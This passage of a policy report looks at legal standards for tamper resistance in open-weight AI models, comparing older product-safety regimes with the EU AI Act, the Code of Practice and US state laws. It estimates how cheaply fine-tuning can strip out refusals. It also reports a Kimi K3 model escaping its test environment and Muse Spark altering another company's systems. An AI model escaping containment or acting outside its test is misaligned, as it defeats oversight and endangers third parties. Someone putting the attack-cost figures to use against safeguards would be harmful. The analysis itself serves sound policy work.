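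Another opioid, Opana ER, showed that a partial defence can increase harm. After its manufacturer reformulated it in 2012, many people who had snorted the drug began injecting it, and injection of Opana contributed to an HIV outbreak in Indiana. In 2017, two years after the guidance had warned of this kind of shift, the FDA asked the manufacturer to withdraw the product, and it did.

A similar shift could happen with AI models. If one developer's model becomes harder to alter, some criminals will switch to another developer's, so a regulator who studied only the protected model would overestimate the benefit. But the other model may be less dangerous than the protected one, whereas heroin was more dangerous than the tablets it replaced. The FDA also had a remedy that no regulator has for published weights, because a manufacturer can stop supplying tablets and people eventually use up the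 old ones.

### New Jersey's smart guns

A smart gun, which New Jersey law calls a personalised handgun, is meant to fire only for an authorised user. It might recognise a fingerprint or a device the owner wears. No company sold one in the United States in 2002, when New Jersey passed its Childproof Handgun Law.

The legislature made the duty depend on whether smart guns were on the market. A manufacturer had to have delivered at least one production model to a dealer anywhere in the country, and New Jersey's attorney general had to have certified that smart guns were available. About three years later, the state's dealers would be allowed to sell only smart guns, with exceptions for groups such as the police. A delivery to one dealer in California could therefore have led to the removal of almost all ordinary handguns from New Jersey's shops.

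In 2014 the German company Armatix tried to sell a pistol that worked with a special wristwatch. A Maryland dealer dropped plans to stock it after receiving death threats, and a California shop where the gun had been on display denied any connection with it. Later that year New Jersey's acting attorney general decided that the pistol did not meet the legal definition, because anyone could fire it while the watch was within about ten inches. In 2017 a security researcher showed that he could defeat the lock with inexpensive equipment.

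Many people on both sides of the gun debate, including the law's sponsor, Loretta Weinberg, blamed it for keeping smart guns off the market. It was probably not the only cause. Gun owners had boycotted Smith & Wesson in 2000, two years before the law passed, after the company agreed with the federal government to adopt safety measures that included developing smart guns. Buyers also worried that a complicated gun might fail in an emergency. But the law gave opponents of gun control a strong reason to stop even people who wanted a smart gun from buying one.

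New Jersey repealed the mandate in 2019. Under the replacement law, a state commission sets performance standards and keeps a list of approved smart guns. Once the list contains a model, each dealer must offer at least one for sale, but customers may still buy ordinary handguns, so the first sale of a smart gun no longer restricts the sale of other handguns. In 2023 the Colorado company Biofire began taking orders for a handgun that recognises fingerprints and faces, although nobody has shown that the repeal encouraged it.

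A law that required tamper resistance of every developer as soon as one achieved it would create a similar problem. A company with a promising method might hide it, and competitors might discourage it from publishing. The effect could be smaller than it was for guns, because university researchers invent many defences and gain more from publishing a success than they would lose from a mandate. A court that follows *The T. J. Hooper* can also impose a duty to use a new device, but only after considering its cost and reliability.

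### Cars that nobody had yet built

In the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970, Congress deliberately set standards that engineers could not yet meet. New cars had to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by the 1975 model year than 1970 models, with a similar cut in nitrogen oxides due a year later. Lawyers call this technology-forcing, because the legislature chooses the result and expects industry to invent the means.

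Congress allowed manufacturers to ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to suspend the 1975 limits for one year. To qualify, a manufacturer had to show that it had tried in good faith to meet the limits and that effective technology was not available in time. The EPA also had to consider the public interest and the findings of the National Academy of Sciences. William Ruckelshaus, who ran the EPA, rejected the manufacturers' requests in 1972, and they challenged his decision in court.

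In *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the federal appeals court in Washington sent the decision back to the EPA. Cars had to meet the emission limits for 50,000 miles, and no test car had yet done so. The EPA had taken results from shorter or less successful tests, adjusted them for factors such as cleaner petrol and better catalysts, and predicted that the manufacturers could comply. The judges accepted that the manufacturers had to prove the technology was unavailable. But the manufacturers had produced substantial evidence, and the National Academy had also found that the technology was not yet available, so the EPA had to show that its prediction was reliable.

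The judges also thought the EPA would do much more harm by wrongly refusing an extra year than by wrongly granting one. A refusal might force manufacturers to stop making cars and lay off workers, but an extra year would make the air somewhat dirtier for a while.

The same opinion describes a risk for the most advanced company, which seemed to be Ford. If Ford paid for equipment to meet the 1975 limits and another large manufacturer failed to meet them, the government would probably relax the limits for everyone, and Ford would have spent the money for nothing.

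Ruckelshaus granted the extra year in 1973 but set temporary limits strict enough that most 1975 models had catalytic converters. Congress postponed the full limits several more times. The hydrocarbon limit applied to 1980 models and the carbon monoxide limit to 1981 models, while Congress relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit. The law missed its deadlines by at least five years but still brought a new technology into ordinary cars much sooner than the manufacturers wanted.

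Some drivers also defeated the technology by removing the converter or using cheaper leaded petrol, which ruins the catalyst. The 1970 law already prohibited dealers from disabling emission controls. Congress extended the ban to repair shops in 1977 and to everyone in 1990, but it did not make manufacturers responsible for every car that an owner altered.

Technology-forcing is riskier for open-weight models than it was for cars. In 1970 chemists already knew that catalysts could clean exhaust gas, and the main problem was making them durable and affordable. If Casper and colleagues are right that no safeguard survives enough fine-tuning, a deadline for permanent safeguards would amount to a ban on open-weight models. Developers might be able to meet a deadline for resisting a stated amount of tampering, but the *International Harvester* judges would have expected the regulator to support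 its forecast with test results.

The court's reasoning is more useful here than its conclusion, because comparing the possible mistakes could lead to the opposite result for open-weight models. An extra year of dirty exhaust did limited harm, and later cars were cleaner. If a regulator wrongly allows a developer to publish a model that helps people make biological weapons, it can't correct the mistake a year later.

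### Customer databases and "reasonable" security

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, has brought data security cases under a general ban on unfair business practices, without any technical standard. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. By the 2000s, firewalls, encryption and strong passwords were established technology, although no combination kept every hacker out.

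*FTC v. Wyndham* (2015) arose after hackers broke into the hotel company's computers three times in 2008 and 2009. According to the FTC, they obtained payment details for more than 619,000 customers and caused at least $10.6 million in fraud. The FTC alleged that Wyndham had stored card details in readable text, failed to use firewalls at critical points and allowed easily guessed passwords. Wyndham replied that nobody had told it what security the law required.

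The federal appeals court in Philadelphia allowed the case to continue. It read the statute as calling for a comparison much like the Hand test. Wyndham could hardly claim surprise after the second intrusion, and a 2007 FTC guide for businesses had recommended several of the missing precautions. The court did not decide whether Wyndham had broken the law, and the parties settled later that year.

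*LabMD v. FTC* (2018) arose after an employee of a small medical laboratory installed file-sharing software on a work computer and accidentally exposed a file with personal information about 9,300 patients. The FTC ordered LabMD to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect such data. The federal appeals court in Atlanta assumed that LabMD's carelessness had been unfair but struck down the order because it did not require the company to do or stop doing anything specific.

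The judges considered what would happen if the FTC later accused LabMD of disobeying the order. An FTC expert would testify that a reasonable programme must include a certain measure, LabMD's expert would disagree, and nothing in the order would settle the question. A judge who sided with the FTC would in effect be adding a requirement to the order and punishing LabMD for having missed it. The FTC has since written more detailed orders, with specific duties such as encrypting data, controlling access and training employees.

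The two decisions are compatible because a general standard can be clear enough to justify a ruling against a company that ignored obvious and repeated problems, yet too vague for an order backed by penalties. By that reasoning, the FTC might succeed against a developer that published a dangerous model without any safeguards, but an order to make the developer's next model "reasonably tamper-resistant" would probably be unenforceable.

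As with the GDPR, the comparison with open weights fails after release, because Wyndham could repair its systems between intrusions.

### Tests, revisions, triggers and copies

The packaging and exhaust rules had an advantage over the other three because their tests produced a number that another laboratory could check. "Reasonable" security has no such number, so companies and the FTC argued about it in court. New Jersey's original law defined a smart gun but listed no tests for reliability or tamper resistance.

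People can cheat a repeatable test if they know exactly how it works. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted installing software in diesel cars that detected an official emissions test and switched on the full emissions controls only during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Developers of AI safeguards can produce a similar gap between test results and real performance without dishonesty, as RepNoise's inventors did by always testing with the same order of training examples. A useful tampering test must therefore fix the budget and scoring but let the tester choose new attacks, as the FDA's laboratory tests do.

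Somebody must also be able to change the test. The CPSC proposed its revised packaging test in October 1990 and adopted the final version in July 1995. Nearly five years was tolerable for bottle caps, but it would be far too slow for defences that outsiders sometimes break within months. The FDA can revise its guidance more easily because the guidance is not binding, but that also means companies can ignore it. Congress had to pass new laws to change some of the exhaust limits, which gave manufacturers a reason to keep lobbying for delays.

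The five rules also differed in what happened to a company that made progress:

| Rule | What made the duty apply or grow | Effect on the most advanced company |
|---|---|---|
| Child-resistant packaging | A regulator's finding that it is feasible | Its design may show that a rule is feasible, but competitors can use other designs |
| Abuse-deterrent opioids | A manufacturer's choice to claim deterrence | It gains a label that weaker products may not get |
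| New Jersey, 2002 | The first delivery to a dealer | Its product starts a ban on ordinary handguns |
| New Jersey, 2019 | A commission's approval of a model | Dealers must stock an approved smart gun |
| Exhaust limits | A date set by Congress | It may lose its investment if others get a delay |
| FTC data security | Harm or likely harm to consumers | No direct reward |

The opioid label gave manufacturers the clearest incentive to improve, but its public health benefits were doubtful. Even a good incentive can lead companies to solve the wrong problem, such as making tablets harder to crush when most people who abuse the drug swallow them whole. Rewarding AI developers for durable refusals might similarly draw effort away from filtering out dangerous knowledge.

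Open-weight models differ from most of these cases chiefly in how far a single defeat spreads. A child who opens a bottle has opened only that one, and a driver who removes a catalytic converter has altered only one car. People can share a method for crushing a tablet, but each of them must still do the work. Suppose it takes 40 hours to defeat a model's safeguard and 10,000 people want the result. They would need 400,000 hours in total if each had to repeat the work, but only 40 hours, plus download time, if one person published the altered model for everyone.

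Stolen customer data is the closest comparison, because one intrusion can expose hundreds of thousands of people and nobody can recall the copies. The comparison is imperfect, because the hackers had to break into Wyndham's own computers, which the company could monitor and disconnect. The packaging rule can tolerate a 20% failure rate because one failure doesn't lead to others. With a published model, the same rate could mean that one attacker in five defeats the safeguards and the other four download the modified model.

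## What do AI laws and codes already ask of those who release weights?

The EU's AI Act and the main laws on advanced models in California and New York set no numerical threshold for tampering with an AI model, whereas American packaging rules state how many children may open a bottle before it fails the test. The EU comes closest, with a code of practice under the AI Act that calls for developers to test their safeguards against fine-tuning attacks. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required developers to take reasonable care over altered copies of their models, but the governor vetoed it.

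### Which models the European rules cover

The EU AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, which is a model that can do many different tasks. The provider is whoever develops the model and places it on the EU market under their own name, even free of charge. According to European Commission guidelines (2025), a developer who uploads a model to a public repository has placed it on the market, so the developer is the provider and the website hosting the file is not. A developer outside the EU can avoid this role by clearly excluding distribution and use in the EU. If another company still builds the model into a product and sells it there, that company becomes the provider.

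The duties depend mainly on how much computation went into training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as additions. The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Above $10^{25}$ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model matches the most advanced ones and classifies it as "with systemic risk". The chapter imposes safety duties only for models in this class.

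A common rule of thumb for training compute is

$$C \approx 6\,N\,D$$

where $N$ is the number of weights the model uses for each fragment of text and $D$ is the number of fragments in its training data. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models come to about $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, less than a quarter of the lower threshold. The best evidence for a durable safeguard therefore comes from models too small to meet the EU's usual test for a general-purpose model.

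Some capable open-weight models also fall below the higher threshold. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B uses about 22 billion of its weights for each token and was trained on about 36 trillion tokens, which gives roughly $4.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. The Commission can still designate such a model as having systemic risk. Kierans and colleagues list the criteria, which include benchmark results and market impact. The Act presumes a large market impact once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to a model, but people can copy open weights without registering.

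A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the training-compute threshold of $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model does not belong in the systemic-risk class, but the Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason. A developer with an excellent defence against tampering would still have to assess the model's risks, and could cite the defence in that assessment.

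### An exemption for open source, with a limit

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. None of these duties concerns resistance to fine-tuning.

A developer is exempt from the first two if it publishes the weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so it mainly reduces paperwork for developers of less advanced models.

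To qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemption, a model's licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a licence fails if it requires extra permission for products with more than a certain number of users, as Meta's Llama licences do. Developers may verify who is downloading a model and may include proportionate terms against uses that would seriously endanger the public, but the guidelines describe the right to modify as free of restrictions. A licence that forbids using the model to poison people therefore seems to qualify, but one that forbids modifying the model to remove its refusals may not.

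Such licence terms would probably have little effect on a criminal. The Centre for Future Generations points out that Meta's licence prohibited military use, yet people allegedly used its models for Chinese military purposes.

### Safety duties for the most advanced models

Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk, whether or not they publish the weights. Providers must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. The article does not mention fine-tuning or set a required level of tamper resistance.

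The details are in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. Signing is voluntary, and following the Code does not conclusively prove that a company has complied with the EU AI Act. A company that doesn't sign must show that it complies by other adequate means. The Centre for Future Generations noted reports that Mistral had committed to the Code, while Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

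Under Measure 5.1, signatories must adopt safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". Jailbreaking means getting around a model's refusals with cleverly worded prompts. Signatories must also take into account how they will release the model. A company that hosts a model can inspect a customer's training data or refuse to offer fine-tuning at all, so refusal training might be robust enough for a hosted model but not for the same model with published weights.

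The Code's examples of safeguards include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and holding back the weights at first. Input and output filters do little once the weights are published.

The testing rules in the Code's appendices are more specific than Measure 5.1:

- **Attacks on the safeguards.** Signatories must test how well their safeguards work, including against fine-tuning attacks. The tests must be broader and deeper if the decision to release the model depends heavily on those safeguards.
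- **A realistic opponent.** When measuring what a model can do, signatories must at least match the skill of the people likely to misuse it. The methods may include fine-tuning.
- **Time and computing power.** Test teams need enough computing power to repeat their tests. The Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most systemic risks and methods.
- **Outside testers.** Independent evaluators must normally test the model too, unless it is at least as safe as one already assessed or the company cannot find anyone qualified.

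Repeated tests would probably have exposed the weakness in RepNoise.

The company may release the model only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable, with a safety margin that allows for people getting around the safeguards. It must then explain the decision to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Its report must compare the risks when the safeguards are in place with the risks when the model's abilities are fully drawn out.

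In the earlier example, a developer's engineers removed a model's refusals with 300 steps of fine-tuning a month before launch. If the model has systemic risk and the developer has signed the Code, it can hardly rely on those refusals to justify the release. It would have to assess the altered model, much as OpenAI did before it published gpt-oss. If the altered model adds little danger, the developer can release the model despite its weak refusals. If the altered model could guide a beginner through making a pathogen, the developer must reduce the risk in some other way or keep the weights private.

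### How robust is "sufficiently robust"?

The Code does not specify how many training steps, how many examples or how much money a safeguard against tampering must withstand. For theft of unpublished weights, it does require companies to plan for attackers comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The drafters could have specified a tamperer's resources in the same way. The duty to guard the weights against theft ends when the company publishes them.

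The glossary defines "state of the art" as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". This is closer to the strictest of the three levels in German law than to the level also called "state of the art", because a method can be at the forefront of research before anyone has shown that it works in practice. Read alone, the definition might seem to require experimental defences such as TAR.

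Measure 5.1 of the European Commission's Code calls for "appropriate" safeguards, however, which the Code defines as suitable and necessary for reducing the risk. A defence that independent testers have broken is hard to call suitable. The introduction to the Code says that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a simpler method conclusively rules out the risk. It also encourages methods that reduce biological risks without unduly harming useful biomedical abilities. That favours a carefully designed data filter over a version of TAR that answers harmless biology questions with nonsense.

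Each company also writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. It must define measurable capability levels for the main dangers, such as chemical and biological weapons, and justify how it uses them. It could add a measurable level of tamper resistance, for example by promising that a filtered model will stay below a certain score on a biology test after 10,000 steps of hostile training. The AI Office could then question whether that was enough, but the company would have chosen the number, and a competitor could choose a lower one.

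The Code also requires signatories to look for incidents in police reports, news stories and research papers. If their model was involved in a death, they must report it within ten days of learning of its involvement, and their later analysis must cover any circumvention of the safeguards. To make companies less afraid of discovering harm, the Code's introduction states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This should help a little, though it does not prevent a victim's lawyer from using the facts in the report.

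CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the chapter as a minimum standard of practice that may shape expectations worldwide. An American plaintiff could cite it, like other voluntary standards, as evidence of what reasonable care requires.

### Does the person who alters a model take over the duties?

Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines suggest a test based on training compute:

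$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{original}}$$

If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the limit for a model with systemic risk is a third of $10^{25}$ FLOP.

Removing safeguards takes far less training than the one-third threshold. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on 550 billion tokens (fragments of text), so a modifier would need more than 183 billion to pass it. Their longest attack used 300 million, about one six-hundredth of that. The hobbyist who removed the refusals from the poisoner's model would also fall far below the threshold.

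The one-third test is only indicative. Removing refusals from a model with systemic risk might significantly change that risk while using very little compute. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's commentary, notes that factors other than compute could make a change significant. The European Commission's FAQ seems narrower, since it says modifiers become providers specifically when they pass the one-third threshold. Neither the guidelines nor the FAQ binds a court, and the EU's Court of Justice would make the final decision.

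Even on the wider reading, the hobbyist probably wouldn't be covered, because a model reaches the market only when someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity, and he posted his copy for free. A business that sold access to the altered model would more likely be covered.

Orrick also points out that the guidelines do not specify whether to add up a company's successive modifications to a model. Four modifications that each use a tenth of the original compute would total 40%.

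A modifier who becomes the provider of an ordinary model only has to document the changes and the new data. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier must notify the European Commission and meet the Article 55 duties for the new version. The Commission's reason is that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. The same reasoning suggests that the original developer should foresee smaller changes, and removing refusals is one of the most predictable.

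### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties for providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Under the Act, it can now fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply. These include Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and published in July 2024.

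For open weights, a regulator's power to obtain and test a model is probably more useful than its power to recall one, because a recall would not reach copies that people have already downloaded. The threat of a fine may also lead a company to test its next model more carefully.

The family of the poisoned colleague could not collect these fines. Kierans and colleagues note that the EU abandoned a proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025. The family would have to sue under national law, or under the Product Liability Directive where it applies.

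### California's vetoed duty of care

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have created the clearest American legal duty regarding altered copies of a model. It covered models whose training used more than $10^{26}$ operations and cost over $100 million, along with some very large modifications of such models.

A developer would have had to take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards against "critical harm", and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of it. Critical harm meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, for instance from a chemical weapon or an attack on critical infrastructure, so the poisoning of one person would not have counted.

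The duty extended to "covered model derivatives", which included exact copies, copies combined with other software, and copies fine-tuned with less than $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations. Every fine-tuning attack in the published tests falls far below that limit. The original developer would therefore have had to take reasonable care to prevent a copy from enabling a critical harm, even if someone else had fine-tuned it to remove its refusals.

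The bill listed factors for judging reasonable care, including how a developer's safety plan compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, but it set no required level of tamper resistance. A court would still have had to decide what to do when every developer's safeguards were easy to remove.

An early version of the bill worried publishers of open weights because it required developers to be able to shut their models down. The legislature removed this impossible demand by limiting the duty to copies under the developer's control, but it kept the duty of care over derivatives.

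Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, and could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

### State laws after the veto

California's next attempt, SB 53, relies on disclosure. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers that use more than $10^{26}$ operations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. These are risks of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

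SB 53 covers the release of open weights, since it defines deploying a model as making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". A developer that publishes weights must therefore produce the same reports as one that hosts its model. A hobbyist who modifies those weights is not covered, because he did not himself use anywhere near the law's threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. The law sets no special standard for open weights, and it does not require a particular safeguard or impose a general duty of reasonable care.

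The law also considers a form of marginal risk, since it does not count a risk as catastrophic if the information behind it is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. A developer could use this exclusion for a model that repeats a chemistry textbook, but not by pointing to another company's unprotected model, an argument the defendant in the poisoning case might make in court.

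Only California's attorney general can seek the penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. If a company promised in its framework to test for fine-tuning attacks and then didn't, the attorney general could sue, so a company that promised nothing about fine-tuning would be safer.

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that was stricter than the final law. It would have prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments brought it close to SB 53. The amended Act requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for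 later ones. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Other state legislation has followed, including Illinois's SB 315 and two California laws of September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let state-approved private organisations certify AI models and given developers of certified models a defence against some injury claims. AB 1405 began as a plan to register AI auditors. Legislators often rewrite bills before passing them, so these early versions may not reflect what developers now owe. The original SB 813 was an interesting approach to tamper resistance because the certifying organisations could have updated their tests as attacks improved.

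### Federal guidance and a review without open weights

The federal government has issued advice but no binding standard for tamper resistance. The second public draft of NIST's AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, came out in January 2025. It recommends that developers predict how people could misuse a model, measure that risk and manage it before release. It also recommends that they consider how little they can do to withdraw or correct a model once its weights are widely available. The draft assesses models by their marginal risk and includes advice for open models, but does not state how much fine-tuning a safeguard should survive.

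Nobody can enforce the document directly, and a draft would be weaker evidence of reasonable care than a final standard.

The Trump administration has since set up a safety review for advanced models that apparently excludes open-weight models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, writes that little is known about the programme. He calls it voluntary in name only, because companies that refuse to cooperate might face export controls or other intervention. He attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association.

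A common argument for the exclusion is that testing an open-weight model is pointless when criminals will use a version without its safeguards. MacCarthy answers that fine-tuning can also remove safeguards from closed models. This reply is rather weak, since a closed model's host can monitor the fine-tuning and stop it.

His other examples are more persuasive. Cybersecurity researchers found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had escaped its test environment, although it did not break into anyone else's systems. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 altered an outside company's systems during a test, and Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor. A review could look for such behaviour in the unaltered model. Reviewers could also account for removable safeguards by testing an altered copy, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, rather than skipping the test.

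### China's guidance

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) are binding. According to the Centre for Future Generations, they apply to both open and closed models and focus on controlling content, protecting intellectual property and safeguarding users' rights. They govern services offered to the public in mainland China, so they cover a business that runs a public chatbot on open weights but may not cover a company that only publishes those weights.

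Official but non-binding guidance deals with open models more directly. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which a Chinese standards committee published in September 2025, warns that flaws in an open-source model can spread to products built on it, and that open models can make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. It does not set a test that safeguards against either risk must pass.

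### The rules side by side

| Instrument | Standard | Reach over altered copies | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Documentation, copyright policy and training summary, with an open-source exemption | A modifier becomes the provider after a significant change | Applies since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | State-of-the-art evaluation and reduction of systemic risk | Same rule for modifiers | Same dates |
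| EU Code of Practice | Safeguards "sufficiently robust" against attacks, including fine-tuning | The original developer must test for fine-tuning attacks | July 2025, voluntary |
| California SB 1047 | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Covered copies fine-tuned with less than $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | No specific duty | In force since January 2026 |
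| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Publish a safety plan and report incidents | No specific duty | Takes effect January 2027 |
| NIST AI 800-1 | Recommendations for managing misuse | Developers should consider that they can't recall weights | Second draft January 2025, voluntary |
| China's Interim Measures | Rules on content, intellectual property and users' rights | Cover public services that use an altered copy | In force since August 2023 |

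No law in the table that is now in force sets a measurable level of tamper resistance. A developer in Europe could satisfy the Code with refusals that fail after 300 steps, provided the altered model poses an acceptable risk. In California, a developer could release a much more dangerous model with the same weak refusals and still comply with SB 53, as long as it disclosed its approach honestly and followed its own framework.

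## What could a regulator reasonably demand now?

A regulator that wanted to go further than these laws could choose among three kinds of rule. Each sample clause below would apply before a developer publishes a model's weights.

- **Survival rule.** A developer may publish a model only if its safeguards still work after fine-tuning.
- **Budget rule.** A developer may publish a covered model only if an independent tester, using the attack budget in the schedule, has failed to raise its dangerous capabilities above the limit in the schedule.
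- **Best-efforts rule.** Before each release of a covered model, the developer must test it against adaptive attacks, adopt proven measures whose cost is proportionate to the risk, record why it rejected others, publish an assessment of the remaining risk, and review its earlier choices. The measures to consider include delaying, restricting or cancelling the release.

A covered model is one that could help someone cause very serious harm once its refusals are removed. The schedule is a list that the regulator can change without new legislation.

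Suppose three developers are about to publish model weights. A large American laboratory has trained a model that could help a biology graduate grow a dangerous virus if its refusals were removed. A firm with twelve employees has fine-tuned another developer's covered model to summarise medical notes. A foreign company with no staff or sales in the regulator's country has a model as capable as the laboratory's.

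| Rule | Large laboratory | Small firm | Developer abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | Fails | Fails | Fails, but can publish anyway |
| Budget | Fails with refusals alone, might pass on biology with filtered data | Can usually rely on the original developer's test | Can publish without a test |
| Best-efforts | Passes if it uses proven measures and holds back a model that is still too dangerous | Passes after a short check of its own changes | Can ignore the rule unless it does business in the country |

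### When safeguards must survive any fine-tuning

The laboratory and the small firm both fail the survival rule because no known refusal training withstands determined fine-tuning. The small firm fails even if its version is no more dangerous than the one already online.

Anyone with the weights can prove a breach by removing the safeguard once, but nobody can prove compliance, however many attacks fail.

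The rule is also easy to game. A developer that adds no safeguards might comply because it has none that could fail, while a more careful developer could not. The legislature could require at least one safeguard, but a developer might then choose the most durable one instead of the most useful, for example by filtering out everything about a single obscure toxin.

In practice, the survival rule would ban open-weight models with refusals. None of the main participants in the July 2026 dispute over open weights asked for a ban.

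### The dispute of July 2026

According to AI Central's *Cui Bono*, the dispute began after the White House accused a Chinese start-up of stealing an American laboratory's capabilities and federal restrictions on open-weight models began to look likely. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft published. More than 270 organisations had signed it by 3 August. Google and OpenAI joined within days, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), but Anthropic did not.

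The signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights after release, and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still oppose prohibition and "premature restrictions", partly because defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. They also argue that outsiders can find and repair weaknesses in open models, while closed ones may fail in ways outsiders can't detect. They want protections that respond to demonstrated harms.

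One event that month supports their point about defenders. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the safeguards on leading closed models blocked its staff's requests for help analysing the attack. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, the staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model they could run on their own servers. This is good evidence about hacking, where attackers and defenders need similar skills, but it has little bearing on biological weapons.

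Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, replied on 27 July that his company had never advocated a ban on open weights, and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Some officials were reportedly considering whether to bar American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models. Amodei thought this would not stop criminals, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release.

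He also disputed the signatories' claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He worries that in biology, a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while building a defence would take years.

The signatories and Amodei disagree less than they appeared to. The signatories want evidence of harm before the government restricts open models, and Amodei wants models tested for danger before release. For a model that might help people make biological weapons, Amodei's approach is safer because nobody can recall the weights after the first disaster. But neither side specified how much tampering a test should include.

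Both sides also have money at stake. Nvidia sells processors to people who run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. The Next Web reported that David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that "they won't stop until they kneecap open source". Anthropic's text doesn't support that accusation, since the tests would apply to its own models too. But the same test might be harder for an open model to pass, because its developer can't promise to watch for misuse after release.

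A third group wants a model's openness to depend on its capabilities. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel propose stricter conditions for more capable models, and some of these models might go only to verified users for approved purposes. They object that developers currently judge their own releases. Within weeks of OpenAI's release of gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting tests comparable to OpenAI's.

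Özcan and her co-authors accept that current tamper-resistance methods either weaken useful abilities or fail to withstand attacks, but think it far too early to dismiss them. That is a good reason to fund research, but not to make any of the methods compulsory.

### How much should a tester be allowed to spend?

The budget rule needs a number, and a regulator could start from what a realistic attacker can afford. The amount of training that a sum of money buys is roughly

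$$D = \frac{M}{p} \times \frac{F}{6N}$$

Here $M$ is the money spent on computing, $p$ is the hourly price of renting one processor, $F$ is the number of useful calculations the processor performs in an hour, and $N$ is the number of weights the model uses for each fragment of text. $D$ is the number of fragments the attacker can train on. The 6 comes from the rule of thumb for training compute.

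If a processor costs $2 an hour and performs $1.44 \times 10^{18}$ useful calculations in that hour, the longest attack on O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, which used 300 million tokens, would take under nine hours and cost about $17. The 3,375-step attack that made every defended model more harmful in Zloczower and colleagues' tests would cost about a dollar if each example is 500 tokens long. Real attackers would pay more because they make mistakes and try several settings, but computing costs are clearly not what limits them.

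For dangerous biology, attackers are more likely to run short of suitable text and of people who can judge the results. A budget should therefore list several resources:

| Resource | Invented budget for a biology test |
|---|---|
| Computing | $50,000 |
| People | Two machine-learning engineers and one biologist for three months |
| Data | Any public text, and text written by any published model |
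| Attempts | As many as the time and computing allow |

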